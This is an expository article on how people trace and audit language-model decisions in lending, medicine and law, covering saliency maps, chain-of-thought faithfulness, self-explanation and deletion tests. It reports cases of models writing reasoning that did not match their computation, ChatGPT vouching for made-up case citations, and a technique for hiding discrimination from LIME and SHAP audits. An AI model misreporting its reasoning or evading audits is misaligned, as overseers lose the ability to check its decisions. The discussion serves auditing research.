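# Tracing how a language model reached a decision in medicine, law and finance: saliency maps, chain-of-thought displays, training-data maps and symbolic solvers

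## What it means to trace a model's decision

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Hospitals, law offices and lenders increasingly use these models to help suggest a diagnosis, apply a statute or judge a loan application. The person accountable for the result usually wants to know how the model reached it, and so does the person it affects. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who needs an explanation to challenge a refusal.

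A trace is any display offered as an account of how a model reached its decision. There are four main kinds: scores on the words of the input, reasoning that the model writes out, views of its training data, and proofs from a logic program. Any of them may persuade a reader, but it is harder to tell whether they show what caused the decision. One reason is the way a language model produces text.

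### Tokens and probabilities

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The network takes the whole sequence and returns a probability for every token that could come next. For the phrase "So long and thanks for", the example network in Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software picks a next token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If it adds "all", then "the" is the most likely next token, at 0.77.

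A model answers questions and makes decisions by the same operation, because an answer or a decision is a likely continuation of the text before it. A model given a loan file that ends in "Decision:" might return a probability of 0.90 for "decline" and 0.07 for "approve" (invented figures). If the software picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, the same file can occasionally get "approve".

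The model calculates the probabilities by arithmetic on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Nearly all current models use the transformer design, which represents each token as a list of numbers and recalculates that list at every layer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) explains that each layer scores how strongly each token bears on each other token, then rebuilds every token's list as a weighted sum over the rest. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations.

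### Why there is no line to point to

Compare an ordinary program. A lender has a rule: decline if debts exceed 40% of income, unless there is a guarantor. An applicant earns 4,000 a month, owes 1,800 a month and has no guarantor. Debts are 45% of income, so the rule gives a refusal. A programmer can write the rule in one line:

`if debts / income > 0.40 and not guarantor: decline`

An auditor can point to that line as the full reason for the refusal, because changing 0.40 to 0.50 would change the outcome and nothing else in the program affects it. Research on explainable AI began partly with expert systems, which were programs built from such rules.

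A language model that reads the same file has no such line, and its weights contain no entry labelled "debt limit". It may have compared 45 with 40, or it may have reacted only to the words "no guarantor" or to an address that resembles addresses in files that lenders turned down. The output "decline" is equally consistent with all of these routes. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes the strategies a model learns in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

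Researchers can recover part of a model's computation. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. But the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and understanding the result took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words, which is too slow for a loan officer with a ten-page file.

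### Written reasoning

The trace most people see is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. Users can prompt for this reasoning with a phrase such as "think step by step", and developers now train many models to produce it unprompted. Some products keep the reasoning out of the visible answer.

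Researchers introduced chain-of-thought to get better answers, and explanation was a by-product. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the process in two steps. Given an input x, the model first draws reasoning r from p(r | x), then draws an answer y from p(y | x, r). The reasoning is part of the input when the model produces the answer, so it can influence the answer, which makes the chain appealing as an explanation. But the formula doesn't specify how much influence the reasoning has. If p(y | x, r) is the same whatever r contains, the reasoning has no effect on the answer.

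Many researchers skip this question. Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

### Right, faithful, plausible

People confuse three questions when they look at a trace: whether the answer is right, whether the trace is faithful (it accurately describes what caused the output), and whether the trace is plausible (it convinces a reader). Any one of these can be true when the other two are not.

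Barez and colleagues describe a kind of case in which a model working on the triangle writes that the third side is 16, then a few lines later adds 13 instead, without noting the change, and gives the correct perimeter. A careful reader would reject this chain. It also cannot be how the model reached its answer, because following it would give 33.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, when it actually relied on the day of the week of the appointment. A doctor would find this trace plausible, but it misreports the cause, and the prediction is worthless. If the model had cited the weekday instead, the prediction would be just as bad and the doctor would find the trace absurd. But the trace would be faithful, and it would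 save the patient from a misdiagnosis by showing the doctor that the prediction had no medical basis.

Real cases usually have some of these three properties but not all. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The sum was right and the account was plausible, but it did not match the two parallel calculations Claude had used. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, all three properties held, and the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, both inside the network and in Claude's written reasoning. When given a cosine too hard for it to compute, Claude sometimes wrote as though it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the network.

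The way developers train language models gives reason to expect plausible traces to outnumber faithful ones. Developers train models on text that people wrote, then adjust them towards responses that human raters prefer. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both stages reward explanations that sound right to people, and that neither stage checks whether an explanation matches the model's computation.

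Researchers use "faithful" in different senses, which causes some confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that other authors call an output "faithful" when it sticks to the user's text, which is different from accurately reporting the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to be sound reasoning as well. The narrower sense, which requires only an accurate report, is more useful for checking decisions because an accurate report of a bad reason shows the reviewer what to fix.

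A reviewer doesn't seem to need a faithful explanation to check a single decision. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider faithfulness unnecessary, since a textbook justification lets a doctor verify a diagnosis even if the model reached it by matching similar cases. Similarly, if the chain of thought gives 1,800 as 45% of 4,000 and the limit as 40%, a loan officer can check the arithmetic and uphold the refusal regardless of how the network reached it. But this check doesn't show the officer how the model will treat the next applicant, or whether it treats applicants from two districts alike.

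Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to establish. Evaluators can compare an answer with the rule and ask readers what convinces them. But as Sun notes, nobody can observe a model's true reasoning and compare the trace with it, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on its own assumptions.

### Asking the model

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model cannot explain its own decision when asked. When a user requests an explanation of an output, the software runs the model again and produces another string of likely tokens that suits the request. An account of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, parameters or activations that produced the original output. If the model has no access to these while it generates the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation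 in one prompt may improve the answer, but it does not base the explanation on the mechanism. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the process it appears to describe.

A well-known case in New York shows the danger of using a model to check its own output. Lawyers filed a brief with citations that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the response was that it was real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

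The argument depends on its "if" condition, and the evidence about that condition has changed since 2024. A transformer uses the activations of earlier tokens to compute each new one, so some information about how it produced O is available when it generates E. It also uses the same weights for both. Whether models use any of this information to explain their decisions is an empirical question.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a good test of whether a model can report how it weighs the factors in a decision. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between items of one type, such as condos or loans, that differed on five attributes. They gave each character a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,000 of the resulting choices, without showing it the weights, and asked it in fresh conversations how heavily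 it weighed each attribute. The correlation between the weights it reported and the weights its choices revealed was r = 0.54, against 0.10 for the original model. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74.

So a self-explanation can contain real information about a decision process, and the claim that it can't is too strong. It is still a poor audit tool, because a correlation of 0.54 accounts for under a third of the variation in the weights. The reports also describe a general policy, which the model may simply have stored as a fact about itself, whereas a loan officer wants to know what drove one particular refusal.

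Work on whether models can detect their current internal states is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, directly into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. The best two, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested four openly available models and added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any injection. The models often reported an injection anyway, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than the injection itself. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) interprets its results more favourably, as evidence of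 a causal link from altered internal states to the reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall record mixed and cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments, in which people confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

Sarkar's practical advice still holds. Readers should treat a self-explanation as an argument to weigh, because they cannot tell from its text whether it is one of the accurate ones.

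### Four displays of one refusal

The four displays might look like this for the applicant with 4,000 in income and 1,800 in debts. The scores and past files are invented.

| Display | What the loan officer would see |
|---|---|
| Saliency map: a score for each input word's share in the output, shown as colour | "no guarantor" 0.46; "1,800" 0.31; "4,000" 0.15; all other words 0.08 |
| Chain of thought | "Debts are 1,800 of 4,000, which is 45%. The limit is 40%. There is no guarantor. Decline." |
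| Data map: a plot of training examples by similarity, or by how the model learned them | The file sits near two past files: a refusal at 47% without a guarantor, and an approval at 44% with one |
| Solver: a program that derives conclusions from formal rules and facts | 40% of 4,000 is 1,600; 1,800 is more than 1,600; no guarantor; therefore decline |

All four support the refusal, and the refusal is correct. But if the model refused because of the address, the chain of thought could still read exactly as it does now. The saliency map might reveal the address's influence, if its scores are accurate. The solver's proof would still be valid, but it would explain the model's decision only if the bank let the solver decide. In that case, a reviewer would need to check the formalisation, which is the translation of the policy and the file into rules and facts.

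Researchers can evaluate these displays with several kinds of evidence. A proof can show that a scoring method must fail on some class of models, whatever the data, but it gives little information about how often the method fails in practice. The most direct evidence of causes comes from experiments in which researchers change a word, a hint or a written step and check whether the model's answer changes. A trace that fails such a test is unfaithful in that case, but passing does not prove that a trace is faithful. Researchers can also search the training data for examples that resemble a case, but to show that those examples caused the answer, they must estimate or measure what the model would do without them. Benchmarks in medicine, law and credit mostly count right answers, so a model can score well however unfaithful its reasoning is.

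Only experiments with people can show whether a trace produces appropriate reliance, meaning that its readers accept the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Legal requirements establish what a bank or hospital must provide to the person affected, but not whether any of the four displays can supply it.

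## How saliency scores are computed and what theory says they can show

Several methods can compute saliency scores, such as the invented 0.46 for "no guarantor" in the loan example, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same ordering). Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things.

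### Gradients

The simplest method uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly and the others stay the same. Training a neural network already requires gradients, so software can compute them for every input at once. For text, each token is represented by a list of numbers. The software multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the results to get the token's score.

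Gradients miss an input's contribution where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of zero even though moving it from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. A loan model's decline score could behave in the same way. If slightly more debt makes no difference once debts are far above the limit, the gradient for debts would be close to zero for the applicants who were declined because of them.

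### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to add up gradients along a route instead of taking one at the end. The analyst picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and the software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The score for input i is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

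The software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, though a translation system needed up to 1,000. The software can check the result using completeness, the property that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the decline score is 0.9 for the file and 0.1 for the baseline, the word scores must total 0.8. If they don't, the sum needs more points.

The scores depend on the choice of baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting the list of numbers representing each token to zeros. No user could type such an input, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so zero is a natural way to represent a word with no importance. Sarpong and Commey show how much the choice can matter with a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁x₂, where both inputs are 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), each input scores ½. From a baseline of (1, 0),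 the scores are 0 and 1. Neither result is wrong, because they compare the same case with different alternatives. Similarly, a refused applicant could get different scores when compared with a blank file than when compared with an approved applicant who has the same income.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave four sets of properties, each of which does single out the method. This strengthens the mathematical case for integrated gradients, but it doesn't establish that a method with these properties can answer a loan officer's question.

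### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In this setting the players are words or facts, and the payoff is the model's output. The idea is to reveal the facts one at a time in a random order, record how much each one changes the output when it appears, and average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

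The sum runs over every set S of facts that leaves out fact i. The term v(S) is the model's output given only the facts in S, n is the number of facts, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the facts in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose Model A reads the loan file. Its decline score is 0.1 with neither fact shown, 0.3 with only the debts, 0.2 with only "no guarantor", and 0.9 with both. Adding the debts first raises the score by 0.2, from 0.1 to 0.3. Adding them second raises it by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. The average, 0.45, is the debts' Shapley value. "No guarantor" adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is 0.35. The two values total 0.8, which is the difference between the score with both facts and the score with neither, so Shapley values are complete too.

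*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known version of Shapley values for machine learning. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of features.

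Applying the formula to a real file raises two problems. The first is the amount of computation. Because n facts have 2ⁿ combinations, 20 words would need more than a million runs of the model, so software samples combinations instead. The second is defining what it means to hide a fact. Most models need a value for every input, so SHAP fills the gap with an average over other cases. To simplify this, the software often treats features as independent, which can create impossible applicants, such as one who pays creditors 1,800 a month from an income of 1,000. Sarpong and Commey argue that anyone who reports "the Shapley value" of a feature without saying how they filled the gaps has reported an underdetermined quantity.

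Shapley values and integrated gradients can also differ when both use the same baseline. For example, a model might output the smaller of two inputs, one rising from a baseline of 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

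### LIME

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces the model with a simple approximation that holds near one case. For text it works as follows:

1. The software makes many copies of the text and deletes random words from each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present, using only a limited number of words. The coefficients are the scores.

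The fit minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the model's output on copy z, g(z) is the linear formula's prediction, and π(z) is the weight.

Saliency scores can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high scores to words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

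The linear formula can also describe the model poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation, although the software can measure how well the formula fits and show that to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that random sampling adds further uncertainty. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that is more worrying for an auditor. A developer can train a model that discriminates on realistic cases but yields innocent-looking LIME and SHAP scores. This works because both methods query the model with odd, incomplete inputs, on which the model can behave differently.

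### Why attention weights are different

Attention weights, the weights that a transformer's layers put on each token, are intermediate quantities in the model's calculation. They look like saliency scores, but they don't measure how the output would change if a word were different. A word can also influence the output by other routes, so colouring the words by their attention weights doesn't reliably explain the output.

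Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence. In one task, the network had to predict from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient had a diabetes code. The rank correlation between attention weights and gradient scores averaged 0.47 for patients without the code and 0.38 for those with it, compared with 0.68 in a simpler network that averaged the words. They also searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the model's score at 0.01.

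Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network alone, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would behave that way. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained entire models to make the same predictions with different attention weights, they found alternatives, but less extreme ones. They then used both sets of weights to guide a simpler model. On the diabetes task, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 0.75 with the original weights and 0.50 with the alternative ones, which suggests that the original weights carried real information. On a similar task about anaemia, the two sets did equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides *an* explanation and shouldn't be expected to provide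 the only one.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and cites later work in which the usefulness of attention depended heavily on the task. Jain and Wallace's correlations, which their critics accept, are probably the more important result for someone checking a decision. A reader who assumes that attention weights show what influenced the output will often be wrong.

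### Two models with the same scores

Gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME do all measure how the output responds to the input. Even so, a correct set of scores can leave out what a reviewer most needs to know. Compare Model A with an equally invented Model B:

| Facts shown | Model A's decline score | Model B's decline score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Debts only | 0.30 | 0.55 |
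| "No guarantor" only | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of debts | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value of "no guarantor" | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In Model B, the debts add 0.45 and "no guarantor" adds 0.35 whichever comes first. The saliency maps for the two models would be identical.

Suppose the bank declines at a score of 0.4 or more. If the debts are removed from the file, Model A's score falls to 0.2 and the applicant gets the loan. Model B's score falls only to 0.45, so the bank still refuses. Removing "no guarantor" instead also reverses Model A's decision but not Model B's. Model A refuses only when both facts are present, as the bank's policy requires. Model B refuses on either fact alone, so it would presumably turn down people the policy protects. An auditor who saw only the saliency scores couldn't tell which model the bank was using.

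The coincidence is easy to arrange because, with two facts, the Shapley values depend only on two differences between scores. The values add up to the score with both facts minus the score with neither, and they differ by the score with debts only minus the score with "no guarantor" only. Raising both single-fact scores by the same amount, here 0.25, therefore leaves the map unchanged.

LIME would do a little better here. If each hidden fact halves a copy's weight, the fitted scores are 0.53 and 0.43 for Model A, and 0.45 and 0.35 for Model B. The formula fits Model B exactly but misses Model A's outputs by up to 0.22. An analyst who checked the fit would see that Model A's facts work in combination, but most saliency maps don't show this information. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses.

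### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem applies to every scoring method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes some cases away from that value. The type of model must be flexible enough to take any shape made of straight pieces, as neural networks of moderate size can. The loan example only illustrates the theorem, because its two yes/no facts can't vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few values.

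The question they consider is how the model behaves near one case. For example, would a slightly higher income raise or lower this applicant's decline score? Someone who sees only the saliency scores has to choose between the two answers. Sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of not reporting it when it is absent. The theorem states that for any rule based on the scores alone:

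sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

If income is the only input, completeness requires its score to equal the output at 4,000 minus the average output over the baseline cases. Suppose one model's decline score falls as income rises through 4,000. A second model's curve could pass through the same point while rising, and differ far from 4,000 by enough to keep the average the same. Both models would give income the same saliency score, but the right advice to the applicant would be opposite. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both. So a positive score doesn't mean that increasing the feature increases the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no influence.

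The theorem concerns guarantees over all models, including contrived ones that nobody would train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined a simple family of curves and networks trained on real data. For the curves f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random, they show that under a mild condition on the baseline the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets, including one of credit approvals, and tested whether the scores could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. These experiments support the theorem's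 practical relevance, but none of the networks was a language model, so the results don't measure how often scores mislead in a system that reads loan files.

Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no scoring method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. This is too broad. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME, and Bilodeau and colleagues describe several situations in which an analyst can get a reliable answer:

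- If the model is itself linear, most methods recover its behaviour correctly.
- If the question concerns a small enough change, the plain gradient answers it, even though integrated gradients and SHAP may not.
- If the analyst can run the model repeatedly, changing the input and observing the output answers the question directly.

Running the model repeatedly is the most useful option for an auditor, but the number of runs needed depends on how narrow the question is. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. Under Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials would detect such an effect 92% of the time, with no false alarms. If ten features may change together, exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials. In the loan example, one run with the debts hidden is enough to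 tell a score of 0.2 from a score of 0.45.

Another option is to score groups of features as well as single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for grouped scores. In the loan case, Model A's scores would be 0.2 for the debts, 0.1 for "no guarantor" and a further 0.5 for the pair. Model B's would be 0.45, 0.35 and 0. These scores show a difference between the models that the Shapley values did not, but a file with 30 facts has 435 pairs to score, not counting larger groups.

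### What to explain in a long answer

So far the output has been a single number, the decline score. A language model that writes a page of reasoning before its decision produces hundreds of tokens, and each one is both an output and an input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that saliency scores for such a model have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things, which the paper calls a contract:

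| Part of the contract | Possible choices for the loan refusal |
|---|---|
| Score being explained | The probability of "Decline", its logarithm, or the raw number behind it |
| What stays fixed | The reasoning written so far, or nothing |
| Output | The word "Decline", or the whole answer |
| Process of generation | One token at a time, or repeated refinement of a full draft |
| Features that can receive a score | The words of the file only, or the model's own words too |

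The last choice causes a mistake that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose the model writes "There is no guarantor" and then "Decline". The scores for "Decline" may fall mostly on the model's own sentence, because that sentence predicts the next word well. A reader could wrongly conclude that the file had little influence. Nguyen measured the effect by applying integrated gradients to the short answers that OLMoE-1B-7B, an openly available model, gave to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total score, the question 25%, the developer's standing instructions 10%, and formatting tokens the remaining 36%.

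Holding the model's own words fixed, so that only the prompt could receive scores, changed almost half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens on average. The choice between explaining a token's probability and explaining its logarithm mattered at least as much. Both always rank possible next tokens in the same order, but the rank correlation between their input scores was only 0.47. A bank that reported one set of scores and a regulator that recomputed the other could disagree about which words mattered, even if neither made an error.

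Holding the reasoning fixed can hide an input's influence from an audit. If the applicant's address led the model to write a harsher assessment, and that assessment led to "Decline", the address would get a low score because most of its influence passed through the text the analyst held fixed. Computing saliency for the whole answer would include this influence, because the calculation adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens the model wrote, but it would also mix in the file's influence on every routine phrase.

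Completeness can fail in some current designs. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the choice of sub-networks jumps, and gradients don't capture the jumps. Even with 200 steps, the median gap between the scores' total and the change in output they should explain was 47%. Holding the choice of sub-networks constant reduced the gap to 17%. Without completeness, the method strictly falls outside Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, but this is little advantage because the scores no longer add up to the change in output. The order of the scores still held some information, since it beat a random order for 91% of outputs in a deletion test.

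Sarpong and Commey propose a broader checklist of ten items for any study that reports saliency scores. Under their proposal, researchers should state the model and the quantity explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline, how they represent a missing feature, and the path or sampling scheme. They should also report the method's mathematical properties, the number of samples and the random seeds, the results of basic checks and of at least one test of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. Sarpong and Commey's example for a credit-risk model fits in one paragraph. In it, they specify 14 features and 1,000 reference cases, and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71, so the scores understate their joint effect. They regard the choice of output and feature as open problems for large language models.

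## Tests that delete the highlighted words

If a saliency map correctly shows which words mattered, deleting those words should change the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two measures that most later tests build on:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the full text, r is the set of highlighted words, and m is the probability the model gives to its original answer. Comprehensiveness is the fall in that probability when the software removes the highlighted words, so a high number is good. Sufficiency is the fall when the software keeps only the highlighted words, so a low number is good, despite the name. A negative result means the model became more confident in that answer.

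These measures can separate the two invented loan models whose saliency maps were identical. Suppose the map highlights only the debts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Decline score, full file | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Debts removed | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Debts alone | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Sufficiency | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Model A depends heavily on the debts but also needs the other fact to reach its score. Model B depends less on the debts, which produce most of its score on their own.

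Most scoring methods rank every word instead of picking a set, so DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention, compared with 0.058 for random scores. On reports of clinical trials, attention matched the evidence people had marked far better than the other methods did, but removing its top words left the output almost unchanged (−0.002). The model was poor at that task, so this is weak evidence about attention in general, but it shows that a highlight can match a reader's expectations and still fail the test.

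Deletion tests also measure something different from completeness. OLMoE's scores missed the required total by a wide margin, but Nguyen found that the size of that gap was only weakly related to performance on the tests (rank correlation −0.26 for deletion). When the software instead started from an empty prompt and added words back in order of score, the ranking beat a random order for 78% of outputs.

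### Texts with holes

The main objection to these tests is that deleting words leaves text unlike the model's training data. For example, removing the highlighted words from "The applicant owes 1,800 a month and has no guarantor" might leave "The applicant a month and has". If the model's score for declining the application then falls, the cause may be the missing facts or the broken sentence.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's response to text with words removed depends partly on factors the test isn't meant to measure, such as the model's random weights before training. They compared five ways of removing words and found that some produce stranger inputs than others. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that odd text can also make a chat model refuse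 to answer.

Comparing the highlighted words with random words partly controls for the gaps that deletion leaves, since random deletions leave gaps too. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) keep the top 20% of words and count how many of 50 random sets of the same size preserve the prediction less well. They also repeat the test, replacing the other words with words from unrelated texts instead of deleting them, so that the length stays the same. In their example, the highlighted words in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" are "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model gives the full phrase a positive score of 0.78 and an empty review 0.50.

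| | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Positive score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Share of the original signal kept | 79% | 39% |
| Random sets beaten | 92% | 68% |

The share kept is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79 in the first case. The highlight is the same in both columns, but the evidence for it is much weaker in the second.

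Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English tasks and found that results sometimes depended on whether the highlighted words were deleted or replaced. In the most extreme case, attention highlights for a Llama 3.2 model beat 86% of random word sets under deletion but only 43%, worse than chance, under replacement. Changing the removal method moved 5 of 28 attention results across the threshold for positive evidence. In 18 of 56 deletion set-ups, the highlighted words did worse than random ones. Most of these cases involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

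A raw comprehensiveness score can hide such failures, because removing almost any text damages the output. Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both versions and treating the evidence as stronger when they agree. This seems to me the minimum for an audit, although both versions use unnatural text and could still mislead in the same direction.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Instead of removing words outright, a gentler test randomly blanks the lists of numbers that represent them. A word's saliency score sets its chance of being kept. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that the sufficiency version of this test favors methods that give higher scores on average, because they keep more of the text, regardless of how they rank the words. On film reviews, random scores kept an expected 80 words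 and got 0.132 (higher is better), while integrated gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089.

Their solution is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share π of the m words:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half the words on average. Squaring them preserves their order and gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which keep 36% of the words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

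With this control, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both main models, a Llama and a Mistral. But when the test removed high-scoring words instead, random scores still matched or beat three of the eight real methods on each model. The real methods also had an advantage only when more than about half the text remained. Huang and Chan say this could be because the models need context to do the task, or because the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Their control makes the comparison between methods fairer, but they acknowledge that the blanked inputs may still differ from natural text.

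### Training the model on missing words

Another response is to train the model on text with missing words. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. During training, the software replaces a varying share of the tokens with a mask marker, and the model learns to restore them. To score a word later, the software replaces it with the same marker and records how far the raw number behind the output falls.

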